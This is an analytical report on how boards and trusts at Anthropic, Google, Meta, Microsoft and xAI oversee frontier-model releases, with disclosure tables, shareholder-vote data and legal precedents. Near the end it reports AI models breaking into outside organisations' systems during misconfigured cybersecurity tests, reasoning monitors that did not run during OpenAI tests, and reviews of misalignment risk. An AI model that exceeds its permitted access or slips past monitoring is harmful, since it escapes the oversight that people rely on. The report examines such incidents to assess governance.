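Comparing the voluntary 2023 announcement with the compulsory prospectus is a reasonable test of what a legal duty to disclose adds.

| Subject | 2023 announcement | Prospectus and reports on it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust's directors | A growing number, and a majority within four years | Four of seven |
| Founders' votes | Nothing | 50.1% on general matters, and when this ends |
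| Employees' votes | Nothing | A separate class with limited votes |
| Overruling the trust | Supermajorities of stockholders, of unstated size | A check on one of the trust's four directors |
| Board committee on safety | Nothing | A safety and risk committee with two members |
| After the founders leave | Nothing | Directors serve staggered three-year terms |
| Who decides on a release | The board, in general terms | No explicit rule |

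Some of this is new rather than newly disclosed. Anthropic created the founders' special share for the listing, so there was no such share to disclose in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 legal account from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a five-member board on which the trust would elect one director at first and eventually three.

Even so, the prospectus was a clear improvement. Four days before Anthropic filed it, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation from The Wall Street Journal, reported that the trust could block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. Anyone can now work out from the prospectus how the founders might defeat the trust, which was not possible from the 2023 announcement.

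The improvement mostly concerns votes, because investors need to know what their shares entitle them to. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had not seen anything in the prospectus that explicitly required managers to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. Readers still have only Anthropic's 2023 statement that it expected the board to "make the decisions of consequence".

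### The seven answers

This section uses the same labels as for OpenAI. Share rights and directors' names count as "shown by evidence", because Anthropic's charter creates the rights and securities law penalises false statements in a prospectus. Statements about what a body is meant to do count as "described only".

| Item | Shown by evidence | Described only | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Overseeing body | Members of the board, its safety and risk committee and the LTBT, and the founders' shareholdings | The trustees' lack of any financial stake in Anthropic | A full list of the trustees' outside interests |
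| 2. Information | The LTBT's right to advance notice of some actions | Safety briefings for the LTBT | Who writes the reports, and how soon directors hear of incidents |
| 3. Decisions considered beforehand | None | Notice to the board and LTBT before some decisions take effect | The number of decisions, and the days of notice |
| 4. Expertise and resources | Directors' and trustees' careers | The trustees' expertise in AI safety | Staff and budget of the committee and the LTBT |
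| 5. Managers | Dario Amodei's total pay for 2025 | The duties of the Responsible Scaling Officer | How far pay depends on safety |
| 6. Decision authority | The LTBT's power over board seats | The chief executive's and the officer's power over releases | Whether the board, its committee or the LTBT can stop a release |
| 7. Record | A restricted release and a delayed training run | Anthropic's reasons for them | Who proposed, approved or opposed them |

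### Who oversees safety and what they stand to gain

The board's safety and risk committee and the LTBT both oversee safety at Anthropic, and it is unclear how they divide the work. The committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Neither is a manager at Anthropic, and the LTBT appointed both. That is a good start, although a committee of two will deadlock if its members disagree. The LTBT sits outside the board and, according to the 2023 announcement, should focus on extreme events and leave day-to-day decisions alone.

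The founders have by far the most to gain from a fast release. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave each with about $4 billion. Another director, Yasmin Razavi, is a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital, and Anthropic's investors elected her before the listing. Anthropic says the trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they are best placed to accept an expensive delay, but they have no direct vote on one.

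The trustees don't work at the company, so what they are told matters even more. According to loops, the charter requires Anthropic to notify them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. An ordinary release to customers may not count as a transfer. The trustees also reportedly receive "regular" safety briefings, but that word made Tarn Cement's first disclosure hard to check. The public record does not show how many decisions the board or the trust considered beforehand, or how long they had to study the test results.

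### Trustees without a safety researcher

The prospectus describes the LTBT as a body of trustees with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". In October four of its five seats were filled:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs a think tank on national security.
- Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis.
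- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist who advises the US government on national security.

None of them made their career in AI safety. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which seems fair on this evidence. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, a few days before the prospectus appeared. Stubbs could probably follow a technical argument about a model's tests, and Bernanke has made large decisions quickly with poor information, but neither would necessarily notice that a test was missing.

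The trust used to have more of this expertise. Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in the field, was one of its first five trustees, of whom only Shah remains. Christiano now sits on the OpenAI committee that can halt a release.

The board's safety and risk committee has the same weakness. Narasimhan has relevant experience, because his company has to prove that its drugs are safe before selling them. Liddell was the chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and a deputy White House chief of staff, according to Anthropic. Dario Amodei is probably the director best able to read a model's test results without help, but the committee is supposed to check his decisions. Outside advisers or a few technical staff could make up for this, but Anthropic does not appear to have disclosed whether the committee or the trust has any.

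### Pay and the Responsible Scaling Policy

Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, according to Ya Libnan. The total does not show how much of his pay depended on safety, but it is less than a thousandth of what a founder's shares were worth at the listing, so a bonus could do little to change a founder's incentives. It would be more useful to know how Anthropic pays senior managers who are not founders.

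Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), deals with releases more directly than the prospectus does. Under the May 2025 version, test results and the case for a model's safeguards go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether to release the model. Before a release, they must share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and the LTBT, but neither body has to approve it. The board approves changes to the policy itself after consulting the LTBT.

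| Body | Training or releasing a model (2025 version) | Changing the policy (2025 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide | Propose |
| Board | Hears before the decision takes effect | Approves |
| LTBT | Hears before the decision takes effect | Gives advice |

The officer in 2025 was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Both people deciding on a release were therefore in the group with the most money at stake. Kaplan presumably understood the models better than any outsider could, and may have been an excellent judge of them.

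Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, so anyone judging a particular release needs the version in force when it came out. The LTBT has reportedly gained the right to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, such as the one METR carried out, and to approve the reviewer. These rights would help the trustees learn about a danger but do not let them stop a release.

The policy and the prospectus describe two separate powers, one over who holds office and one over decisions about models. The LTBT can replace directors, and the board can replace the chief executive, but under the 2025 rules managers decided on a model unless the board chose to intervene. If the trustees objected to a release planned for four days later, they would have to persuade the directors to intervene, or replace enough of them, before then.

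### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model only to a limited group of organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. This is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold a model back. Anthropic probably gave up some revenue, though a company short of computing power loses less by limiting its customers. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more than the roughly $800 billion of computing it has already committed to buy.

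The board's part is much less clear. Anthropic stated in its technical report on the model that the RSP did not require the restriction. The decision therefore rested at least partly on judgement outside the written rules, and an outsider cannot tell from those rules whose judgement it was. Anthropic's public explanations do not appear to mention a vote by the directors or advice from the LTBT. The trustees may have pressed for the restriction, or they may only have been told of a decision that managers had already made.

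In the format for AI developers, a single restricted release also counts as several decisions: whether to let staff use the model internally, which outside organisations could have it, and when other customers could. The directors could have considered any one of these without the others.

### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The company will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

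The announcement is surprising given the October prospectus. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, because the company thought most such measures would work only if the whole industry adopted them. In February, Anthropic had also dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Either the company changed its mind within about a month or the prospectus understated what it was willing to do. Either way, the prospectus was a poor guide for investors to how the company would behave.

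The delay is the better of the two tests because starting a large training run is a clear decision with a date. A listed company's board would normally hear about a six-week delay to its most important product. But the public accounts present the delay as Amodei's announcement and do not appear to describe a board vote, a recommendation from the safety and risk committee or any request from the trust. The 14-day wait would give the committee time to read test results before Anthropic uses a model to help develop its successor, but nothing published indicates that the committee will use the time that way.

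Both decisions are evidence that Anthropic's managers can slow down when they think they should, but not that anyone could make them do so against their wishes. OpenAI has published less about its August pause than Anthropic has about these two decisions, but the chair of OpenAI's safety committee has testified to requesting two delays. Anthropic could provide something comparable by publishing the dates its committee and the LTBT heard of each plan, and whether either could have refused it.

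### Anthropic's case for the trust and the case against it

Anthropic's argument for the LTBT is that members of the public who might suffer from a dangerous model cannot hold the company's directors to account. They cannot negotiate terms with the company, as customers and suppliers can, or remove or sue its directors, as shareholders can. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation allows its directors to consider the public but gives them little reason to. The LTBT is meant to give them that reason, as a "different kind of stockholder" that can dismiss most of the board and makes no money from the company.

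On this view, the trust does not need a veto over releases. Directors who know the trustees can remove them will ask harder questions, and the trustees can also offer advice, which Anthropic lists as part of their role. In 2023, Anthropic publicly called the trust an experiment it was not yet ready to recommend to others, and it kept a way to change the design in case it had made a mistake.

Critics mostly doubt that the trust would have real power in a conflict. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that an unpublished agreement could leave the trustees weak even if nobody intended it to, and that OpenAI's history is a reason not to trust arrangements on paper. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character and notes that the founders helped choose the first ones. Trustees now choose their own successors, which should make them more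 independent over time, though loops suspects the unpublished agreements may contain further rules.

The critics have the stronger argument about the founders. Anthropic's structure is strong protection against impatient shareholders, who cannot elect any directors while the founders agree among themselves, but much weaker protection against the founders, who run the company, elect three directors and have a seat on the committee that can challenge the trust's choice of a fourth. Anthropic answers that the founders care about the mission more than anyone. That may well be true now, but the trust would matter most if that changed.

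The threat of dismissal works only if directors believe it. Removing directors takes time, and a company cannot easily take back a model once outsiders have it. The trustees are not publicly known to have removed anyone, and they left one of their own board seats empty for at least five months.

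## Filling in the disclosure for Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI build frontier models inside companies with other large businesses, so the board at the top oversees much more than AI. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is part of Google, which belongs to Alphabet. Alphabet's ten directors also oversee a search engine, a cloud business, YouTube and self-driving cars. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, a rocket company.

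Alphabet can afford to delay a model more easily than a company that sells little besides AI models. But it also has more layers of managers between its directors and the people who test its models, so outsiders need to know what each layer decides.

### Alphabet's board and its new risk committee

Most of what outsiders know about Alphabet's board comes from the company's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Seven of the ten directors are independent. The chair is John Hennessy, a computer scientist and former president of Stanford, rather than the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Alphabet is a traditional for-profit corporation, as Lévesque notes, so its directors have no stated public benefit to weigh against shareholders' interests.

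Alphabet's full board is ultimately responsible for AI risk. In October 2025 it set up a Risk and Compliance Committee to help oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. Alphabet doesn't mention AI in its proxy statement's list of the committee's duties, but says elsewhere in the statement that the committee covers AI risks "as needed".

The risk committee's three members, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, also make up the whole Audit Committee, so this arrangement does little to prevent the overloading of audit committees that the OECD warns about. The Audit Committee met thirteen times in 2025. Washington also chairs the pay committee and is president and chief operating and financial officer of Salesforce. The risk committee met only once in 2025, though it had existed for less than three months.

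The committee can investigate any matter with full access to Alphabet's records, facilities and employees, and it can hire outside advisers at Alphabet's expense without asking managers. It could, for example, question a DeepMind researcher about a failed test. The proxy statement doesn't show whether it has ever done so, and the committee's listed duties do not include stopping a release.

Alphabet describes its board as having "unparalleled technical and scientific depth". The careers of Hennessy and Frances Arnold support this. Arnold is a biochemical engineer at the California Institute of Technology and could probably follow a test of whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Both sit on the governance committee, not the risk committee, but they can attend the risk committee's meetings, which are open to all directors.

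Alphabet's conflict-of-interest rules have a gap that matters for an AI developer. The Audit Committee has to approve deals between Alphabet and its directors, but a deal with another company is exempt if the director's only interest is a seat on that company's board or a stake below 5%. Under this policy, the fictional Wexcombe's purchases from the cloud company where Tobias Renn is a director would not count as related-party transactions.

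Google's two founders, who are both directors, can decide who sits on the board. Larry Page holds 27.4% of shareholders' votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%, mostly through shares with ten votes each. Together they can remove any director without giving a reason.

### Who approves a Gemini release

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) is unusually direct about who approves a release. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves new models, and other reviews cover the products that Google builds with them. The report doesn't name the forum's members or anyone who can overrule the forum.

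The safety framework is vaguer. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases a model that has reached one of its danger thresholds. That function may be the Launch Review forum, but the framework doesn't identify it. The governance section is a single paragraph that describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" but names no person or body. A commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reasonably calls this section "thin".

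Who decides matters more because the framework leaves so much to judgement. For example, Google can consider whether rivals already offer similarly capable models with few safeguards, in which case its own release may add little risk. That argument is sensible, but it is also convenient for anybody who wants to launch. Readers would trust the conclusion more if they knew that the people who reached it did not depend on launches for their bonuses.

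| Decision | Who decides at Google |
|---|---|
| Large training run | Not stated |
| Internal use | The unnamed "governance function", for high-risk uses of models that have reached certain thresholds |
| Release | The Launch Review forum, or the "governance function" |
| Restart after an incident | Not stated |
| Framework change | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review it |

Google's framework is better on internal use than much of the public record for other developers. It requires approval before staff use such a model for high-risk work, such as automating AI research. But if the governance function accepts the risk, Google can give a model to a small group of trusted outside testers without fully assessing its dangerous capabilities. Under the format for AI developers, that access would already count as a release.

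Alphabet directors have a more direct link to this work through the AGI Futures Council, where they sit with senior Google managers. The council advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence. Google doesn't describe the council as having a role in approving individual models, and the progress report doesn't name the directors on it. Dataconomy describes two more bodies that oversee DeepMind's research and development, a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council. Neither appears in the framework's governance section, so an outsider can't tell whether they still exist or how they relate to the forum that approves releases.

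Alphabet's full board probably hears about most releases through management. It met eight times in 2025, about once every six or seven weeks, while a release decision may take only days. Alphabet states that the full board discusses AI strategy "regularly and extensively", but those discussions may not cover an individual model's test results.

The managers' pay gives them little obvious reason to slow down. Alphabet pays its top executives mainly in shares, and part of the award depends on how its shareholder returns compare with those of other large companies. Its summary of pay practices doesn't mention AI safety.

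### A model held back for safety

Google has publicly shown restraint at least once. In autumn 2026 it released Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, only to vetted cybersecurity experts because hackers might misuse it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* quotes Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukçuoğlu, as writing that a safe release "requires a phased approach". As with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, a manager explained the decision, and the directors' part in it is unclear.

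Another delay shows why a company should publish its reasons. Google reportedly postponed Gemini 3.5 Pro because the model had missed internal coding targets (Pal, 2026, *Google’s next Gemini upgrade might not arrive as soon as expected*). A count of delays would treat that decision and the one about Argon alike, although only the Argon decision concerned safety.

### Meta and Microsoft

Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has even more control than Page and Brin. He holds 60.8% of Meta's votes, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. Zuckerberg is also the chief executive. If Meta's other directors tried to stop a release he supported, he could replace them.

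*Meta AGM Results* lists twelve directors elected at Meta's 2026 meeting. Several run or invest in technology companies, so a full answer to the first disclosure item would list their stakes in other AI developers. Meta could also clarify what "leadership team" means in its 2025 safety policy by adding a few job titles.

Microsoft seems to be ahead of Alphabet on the first item, making particular directors responsible. Shareholders who wanted Alphabet to assign AI to a board committee cited Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast as companies that had already done so. But a committee that oversees "responsible AI" may have no say over a particular model. Microsoft also sells other developers' models, including OpenAI's, to its cloud customers, so its disclosure would have to distinguish decisions about those models from decisions about its own.

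The SEC's disclosure rules don't require Meta or Microsoft to identify who approves a model.

### xAI under SpaceX

SpaceX's board became responsible for xAI through two mergers. xAI first merged with X, the social media company formerly called Twitter. Then, on 2 February 2026, Elon Musk announced that SpaceX had acquired xAI (Berg, 2026, *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*). The deal valued xAI at about $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion (The Next Web, 2026). AI and social media made up only about a fifth of the value overseen by SpaceX's directors, and the rest was mostly rockets and satellites.

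SpaceX had to disclose more about who controls it because it planned to sell shares to the public. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that the company filed confidentially on 1 April, and the filing became public in May. SpaceX explains in the prospectus that Musk can elect a majority of the board as long as he holds most of the Class B votes. He can also elect the remaining directors as long as he holds most of the votes overall.

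This makes SpaceX a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, and it intends to use the exemptions this allows. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors or independent pay and nominating committees, but it still needs an independent audit committee. SpaceX's controlling holder is Musk, its chief executive, so any director who wanted to block a new version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, against his wishes would owe their seat to him. Anthropic is also a controlled company, but its controlling holder is the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

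The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that xAI's policy named no oversight body. That was before the merger with SpaceX, so the finding doesn't show who oversees the models now. SpaceX could clear this up by naming the directors responsible for xAI and stating whether they consider model releases in advance.

### What shareholders asked for

Shareholders of large technology companies have begun asking for board oversight of AI, but have so far won little support from other shareholders. At Alphabet's 2026 meeting, a Canadian investor association acting for the United Church of Canada's pension plan proposed adding AI to the Audit Committee's charter. The committee would have formally overseen responsible AI development and AI-related risks to human rights, and discussed significant matters with the full board. According to the proposal, Alphabet removed civil and human rights from its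 committees' charters in October 2025, where they had been since 2020.

Alphabet opposed the change. It argued that AI is too central to its business to leave to one committee, that the full board already oversees it, and that broad charters let committees adapt as risks change. The first argument has some force, since we wouldn't expect a board to leave oversight of the company's main business to a committee. But the full board can keep its responsibility while a committee of three directors does the detailed work, as an audit committee does with the accounts. A broad charter also makes it harder for shareholders to know which directors to hold responsible.

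| Company and year | Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2026 | Add AI oversight to the Audit Committee's charter | 3.7% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on risks from the data used for AI | 12.3% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on risks from the data used for AI | 10.2% |
| Amazon, 2025 | Independent assessment of how the board oversees AI's human rights risks | 10.3% |
| Amazon, 2026 | Set up an AI advisory council focused on workers | 0.001% |

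PRI's *Human Rights Impact of AI Deployment at AMAZON.COM, INC* records Amazon's 2025 proposal. GeekWire reports that Amazon's board opposed it and every other shareholder proposal that year. Glass Lewis supplies the other figures.

Founders' votes explain only part of these results. If Page and Brin cast all their votes against the charter proposal and all other shareholders voted, about 8% of the other votes supported it. The same calculation gives about 26% for the data proposal at both Alphabet and Meta. Most of Alphabet's other shareholders voted to give every share an equal vote, so they were willing to vote against the founders when they thought a proposal had a good case.

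The charter result is still surprising because, in a 2024 Glass Lewis survey cited in Society for Corporate Governance (2026), 65% of US investors wanted companies to clearly disclose the board's role in overseeing AI, and nearly half wanted that role written into charters or similar documents. Glass Lewis suggests that investors are reluctant to overrule a board without a clear problem, and may worry that audit committees already have too much to do. A proposal to add AI to the risk committee's charter might have won more support. So might a request that Alphabet disclose who can stop a release, since that would leave the board free to organise itself.

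Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, the first year with ten or more such proposals. Getting a proposal onto the ballot may also have become harder. In the 2026 season, the SEC stopped reviewing companies' requests to exclude proposals. None of the seven proposals Amazon sought to exclude that season went to a vote, compared with four of twelve the year before.

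### How many large companies disclose AI oversight

Published figures for the share of American companies that disclose board oversight of AI range from 8% to more than half, mostly because they cover different companies and count different things.

| Companies | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,048 US companies, January 2026 data | Any disclosed board-level oversight of AI | 8% |
| S&P 100, 2025 proxy statements | Board-level oversight of AI, including by the full board | 54% |
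| Fortune 100, reported in February 2026 | AI oversight assigned to a specific committee | Nearly half |
| S&P 500, 2026 proxy statements | AI experience cited for at least one director | 37% |

The 8% figure comes from *Mind the Governance Gap* by the voting adviser ISS, which found 245 such companies in its governance database. The S&P 100 figure comes from Glass Lewis' review in *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026) and the Fortune 100 figure from *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026), both published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Nikitas's *AI Governance Appears on Corporate Radar* describes an earlier count by ISS's corporate arm, which found some disclosure of board oversight at about 15% of the S&P 500. Very large companies evidently disclose far more than the rest, as they did on climate.

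Claims of AI expertise on boards have grown quickly. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that the share of S&P 500 companies citing a director's AI experience rose from 11% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, while the share of individual directors cited for it rose from 1% to 5%. Some of the increase is probably recruitment, but some may come from rewritten biographies, since the article describes companies "highlighting" their directors' experience and that is much quicker than finding a new director. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* puts AI expertise at under 3%, using data from December 2025. As with climate expertise, the figure depends heavily on who counts as an expert.

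The share of companies that warn about AI has grown faster than the share that describe who oversees it. The Conference Board found that 83% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023.

Climate disclosure began at a similarly low level. By the TCFD's older count, 5% of large companies described their board's climate oversight in 2017. ISS's 8% includes many smaller companies, which usually disclose less, so companies probably report AI oversight more often now than they reported climate oversight in 2017. They have reached this level without a widely adopted set of questions like the TCFD's, so each company decides for itself what counts as an answer. Alphabet's statement that its full board oversees AI would qualify as a "yes" in the S&P 100 count, even though it doesn't identify who can stop a Gemini release. Most of the other companies use AI rather than develop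 frontier models, so even a complete answer from them would be a poor template for Google or xAI.

### The four developers and the seven items

In the table, "not public" means that Alphabet's proxy statement and Google's progress report and safety framework don't contain the answer. A dash means that the documents cited for that company don't answer the question, though the company may have published an answer elsewhere.

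| Item | Google | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Overseeing body | Alphabet's full board, with a three-member risk committee "as needed" | Directors named, but responsibility for AI — | A board committee, according to shareholders at Alphabet | SpaceX's board, though responsibility for AI — |
| 2. Information | "Regular" board discussions of AI strategy. Who reports on models, and how soon directors hear of incidents: not public | Cybersecurity only, under SEC rules | Cybersecurity only, under SEC rules | — |
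| 3. Decisions considered beforehand | Not public | — | — | — |
| 4. Expertise and resources | Directors' careers, and a right to hire advisers. Committee's staff and budget: not public | Directors' skills, under SEC rules | Directors' skills, under SEC rules | SpaceX directors' backgrounds, in its prospectus |
| 5. Managers | Launch Review forum, but its members are not public. Executives' pay mainly in shares | A "leadership team" in 2025. Top executives' pay | Top executives' pay | Top executives' pay, in SpaceX's prospectus |
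| 6. Decision authority | The forum approves releases. Who can overrule it: not public. Two founders can replace the board | The "leadership team" in 2025. Zuckerberg can replace the board | — | No oversight body named in 2025. Musk can elect most of SpaceX's board |
| 7. Record | Gemini 4 Argon withheld from the public in 2026. The board's part: not public | — | — | — |

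## Checking that the oversight described takes place

Most public descriptions of how AI developers oversee risk come from the developers themselves. Readers can check parts of these descriptions against other documents and events. To check the rest, they depend on those with more access, such as auditors, regulators and courts, who mostly examine matters other than risk oversight.

### Five checks

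The examples here come from the full disclosure of Wexcombe AI, the invented developer.

1. Compare the disclosure with the committee's charter and the company's filings. Wexcombe states that its safety committee can stop a release. If the charter only lets the committee "review and advise", the committee probably has no veto.
2. Look for dates and counts, and see whether they agree. Wexcombe reports two delayed releases, of 9 and 23 days. The notes it publishes with each model should add up to the same 32 days.
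3. Choose an incident that became public and find out when the directors heard about it and what they did.
4. Read last year's version alongside this year's. If "every release" has become "every major release", the committee may have missed one.
5. Find out who has verified the disclosure, what they saw, who paid them and who could edit their findings.

A reader can record the results with the labels used for OpenAI and Anthropic (shown by evidence, described only, not public), plus a fourth, "contradicted". A contradicted claim should also lower the reader's trust in the claims nobody can check, since the same people wrote them.

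The incident check needs the dates when the incident happened, when staff recognised it and when the directors heard about it. The break-ins described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) show why. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had got into outside organisations' systems three times during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some. Staff found these in August, while gathering material for METR, and discovered a fourth break-in, from January. Apparently nobody had noticed it for about seven months, so staff could not have told the directors during that time. A promise to tell the board within 24 hours limits only the delay after someone notices an incident.

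Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The outside review had proved useful before METR read a word.

OpenAI's record shows how the other checks work. OpenAI had stressed the importance of monitoring the models it uses internally. Yet Not For Private Gain points out that, by OpenAI's own account, the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the tests behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had also promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year and "potentially" update it. The framework is now out of date, but OpenAI may still have kept its promise, since it committed only to the review. The date of the last review would show whether it did.

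### Signs of an empty disclosure

| Problem | How it shows | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | The text would be equally true of another company or another risk | Which decision did the committee change this year? |
| A committee that meets but is not told | The number of meetings appears, but not who wrote the reports or when incidents reached the committee | When did the committee hear about a particular incident? |
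| Authority that nobody has used | The committee "can" delay a release, with no example | How often did it delay, refuse or change something? |
| Experts without staff | Impressive biographies, but no budget or headcount | Who analyses the test results for the directors, and who employs that person? |
| Overlapping boards | The same names appear on the overseeing body and the body it oversees | Who votes when the two bodies' interests differ? |

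Boilerplate is the easiest problem to detect. Wexcombe's first attempt would pass as a drug company's disclosure if a reader replaced "AI" with "medicines". Text-analysis software can find such passages in bulk, as it has in climate reports, but it cannot be used to check whether a specific sentence is true.

Unused authority is harder to judge. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are not known to have removed a director, but they may have been satisfied with all of them. Readers can look for occasions when a reasonable overseer would have acted, such as a serious incident or an objection from the head of safety. If the overseer let several of these pass without even requesting more information, the power probably has little influence.

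Some overlap between boards is useful because a director who sits on both knows more about the company. But the amount of overlap matters, and at OpenAI nearly all the directors sit on both boards.

A committee that meets but isn't told about the risks it oversees may be the hardest failure to detect from outside, because everything disclosed about the committee can still be true. Outsiders usually need the minutes to discover the problem.

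### What the records revealed at Blue Bell and Boeing

Delaware law lets shareholders inspect some of a company's records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Two lawsuits show how much these records can add to a company's public statements.

Blue Bell Creameries, an American ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 in which three people died. A shareholder obtained board records and sued the directors. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety and no regular schedule for discussing it. Managers had received repeated warnings, including positive listeria tests, but the minutes did not show that they had told the board. They had given the directors some favourable information about food safety.

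The directors pointed out that Blue Bell had sanitation manuals and that government inspectors visited its plants. The court replied that this did not show that the board was overseeing food safety. A disclosure listing the manuals and inspections would still have been accurate and quite reassuring.

Boeing's records contradicted public statements about its board. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. David Calhoun, a director who later became chief executive, told journalists that the board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the aircraft. The Delaware Court of Chancery described these statements as false in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). The directors held their first call about the crash more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional. No board committee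 had been responsible for aircraft safety.

Both rulings came before trial, when judges have to accept a complaint's factual allegations. The cases then settled, for $60 million at Blue Bell and $237.5 million at Boeing, so no court made final findings about either board. But the rulings did establish that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a way of hearing about the company's central risks, and must not ignore what they hear. A dangerous model would arguably be a central risk for an AI developer, especially now that state laws regulate how developers handle such risks.

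Anthropic is a Delaware company with public shareholders, so one of them could ask for the minutes of its safety and risk committee. The shareholder would need some evidence of wrongdoing, which usually comes after the harm. In 2025 Delaware also narrowed what shareholders can normally obtain to formal documents, such as minutes and the papers that directors received. Those are the documents that matter most here, though lawyers often edit minutes with a future lawsuit in mind.

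### Assurance and audits

Companies can also pay an accounting or engineering firm to check their disclosures before anything goes wrong. Many sustainability reports come with the firm's statement on what it found, known as assurance. Under limited assurance, the firm reports only that it found no sign of a material error. Reasonable assurance, the level used in financial audits, requires more evidence, and the firm gives an opinion on whether the report is free of material error. EU law requires companies covered by its sustainability reporting rules to obtain limited assurance.

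Assurance can make a disclosure more reliable without making it more informative. A firm checking Tarn Cement, the invented company, could count the quarterly reports to its sustainability committee and confirm that the board paper on the new kiln used a carbon price of €90. The firm would not judge whether approving the kiln was wise. It could also easily verify Tarn's vague first answer, because a few emails would be enough to support "regular updates".

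Audits of AI developers face an extra difficulty. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk about "auditing" before the science can support it. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. This is a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe, but a much weaker one to checking, for example, that three directors received the test results on 3 March, which an ordinary accountant could do. The auditors whom Illinois will require from 2028 could sensibly start with checks of that kind.

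### METR's reviews of Anthropic

So far, outside reviewers have mostly taken on the harder subject. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models, and METR has reviewed parts of them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

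They had read the internal version, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring and had no way to discover the mistake.

The review's terms were weak. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But when a company has a veto, readers see only the reviews it allowed.

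The terms improved within weeks. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that the company had redacted something and whether any findings depended on it. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

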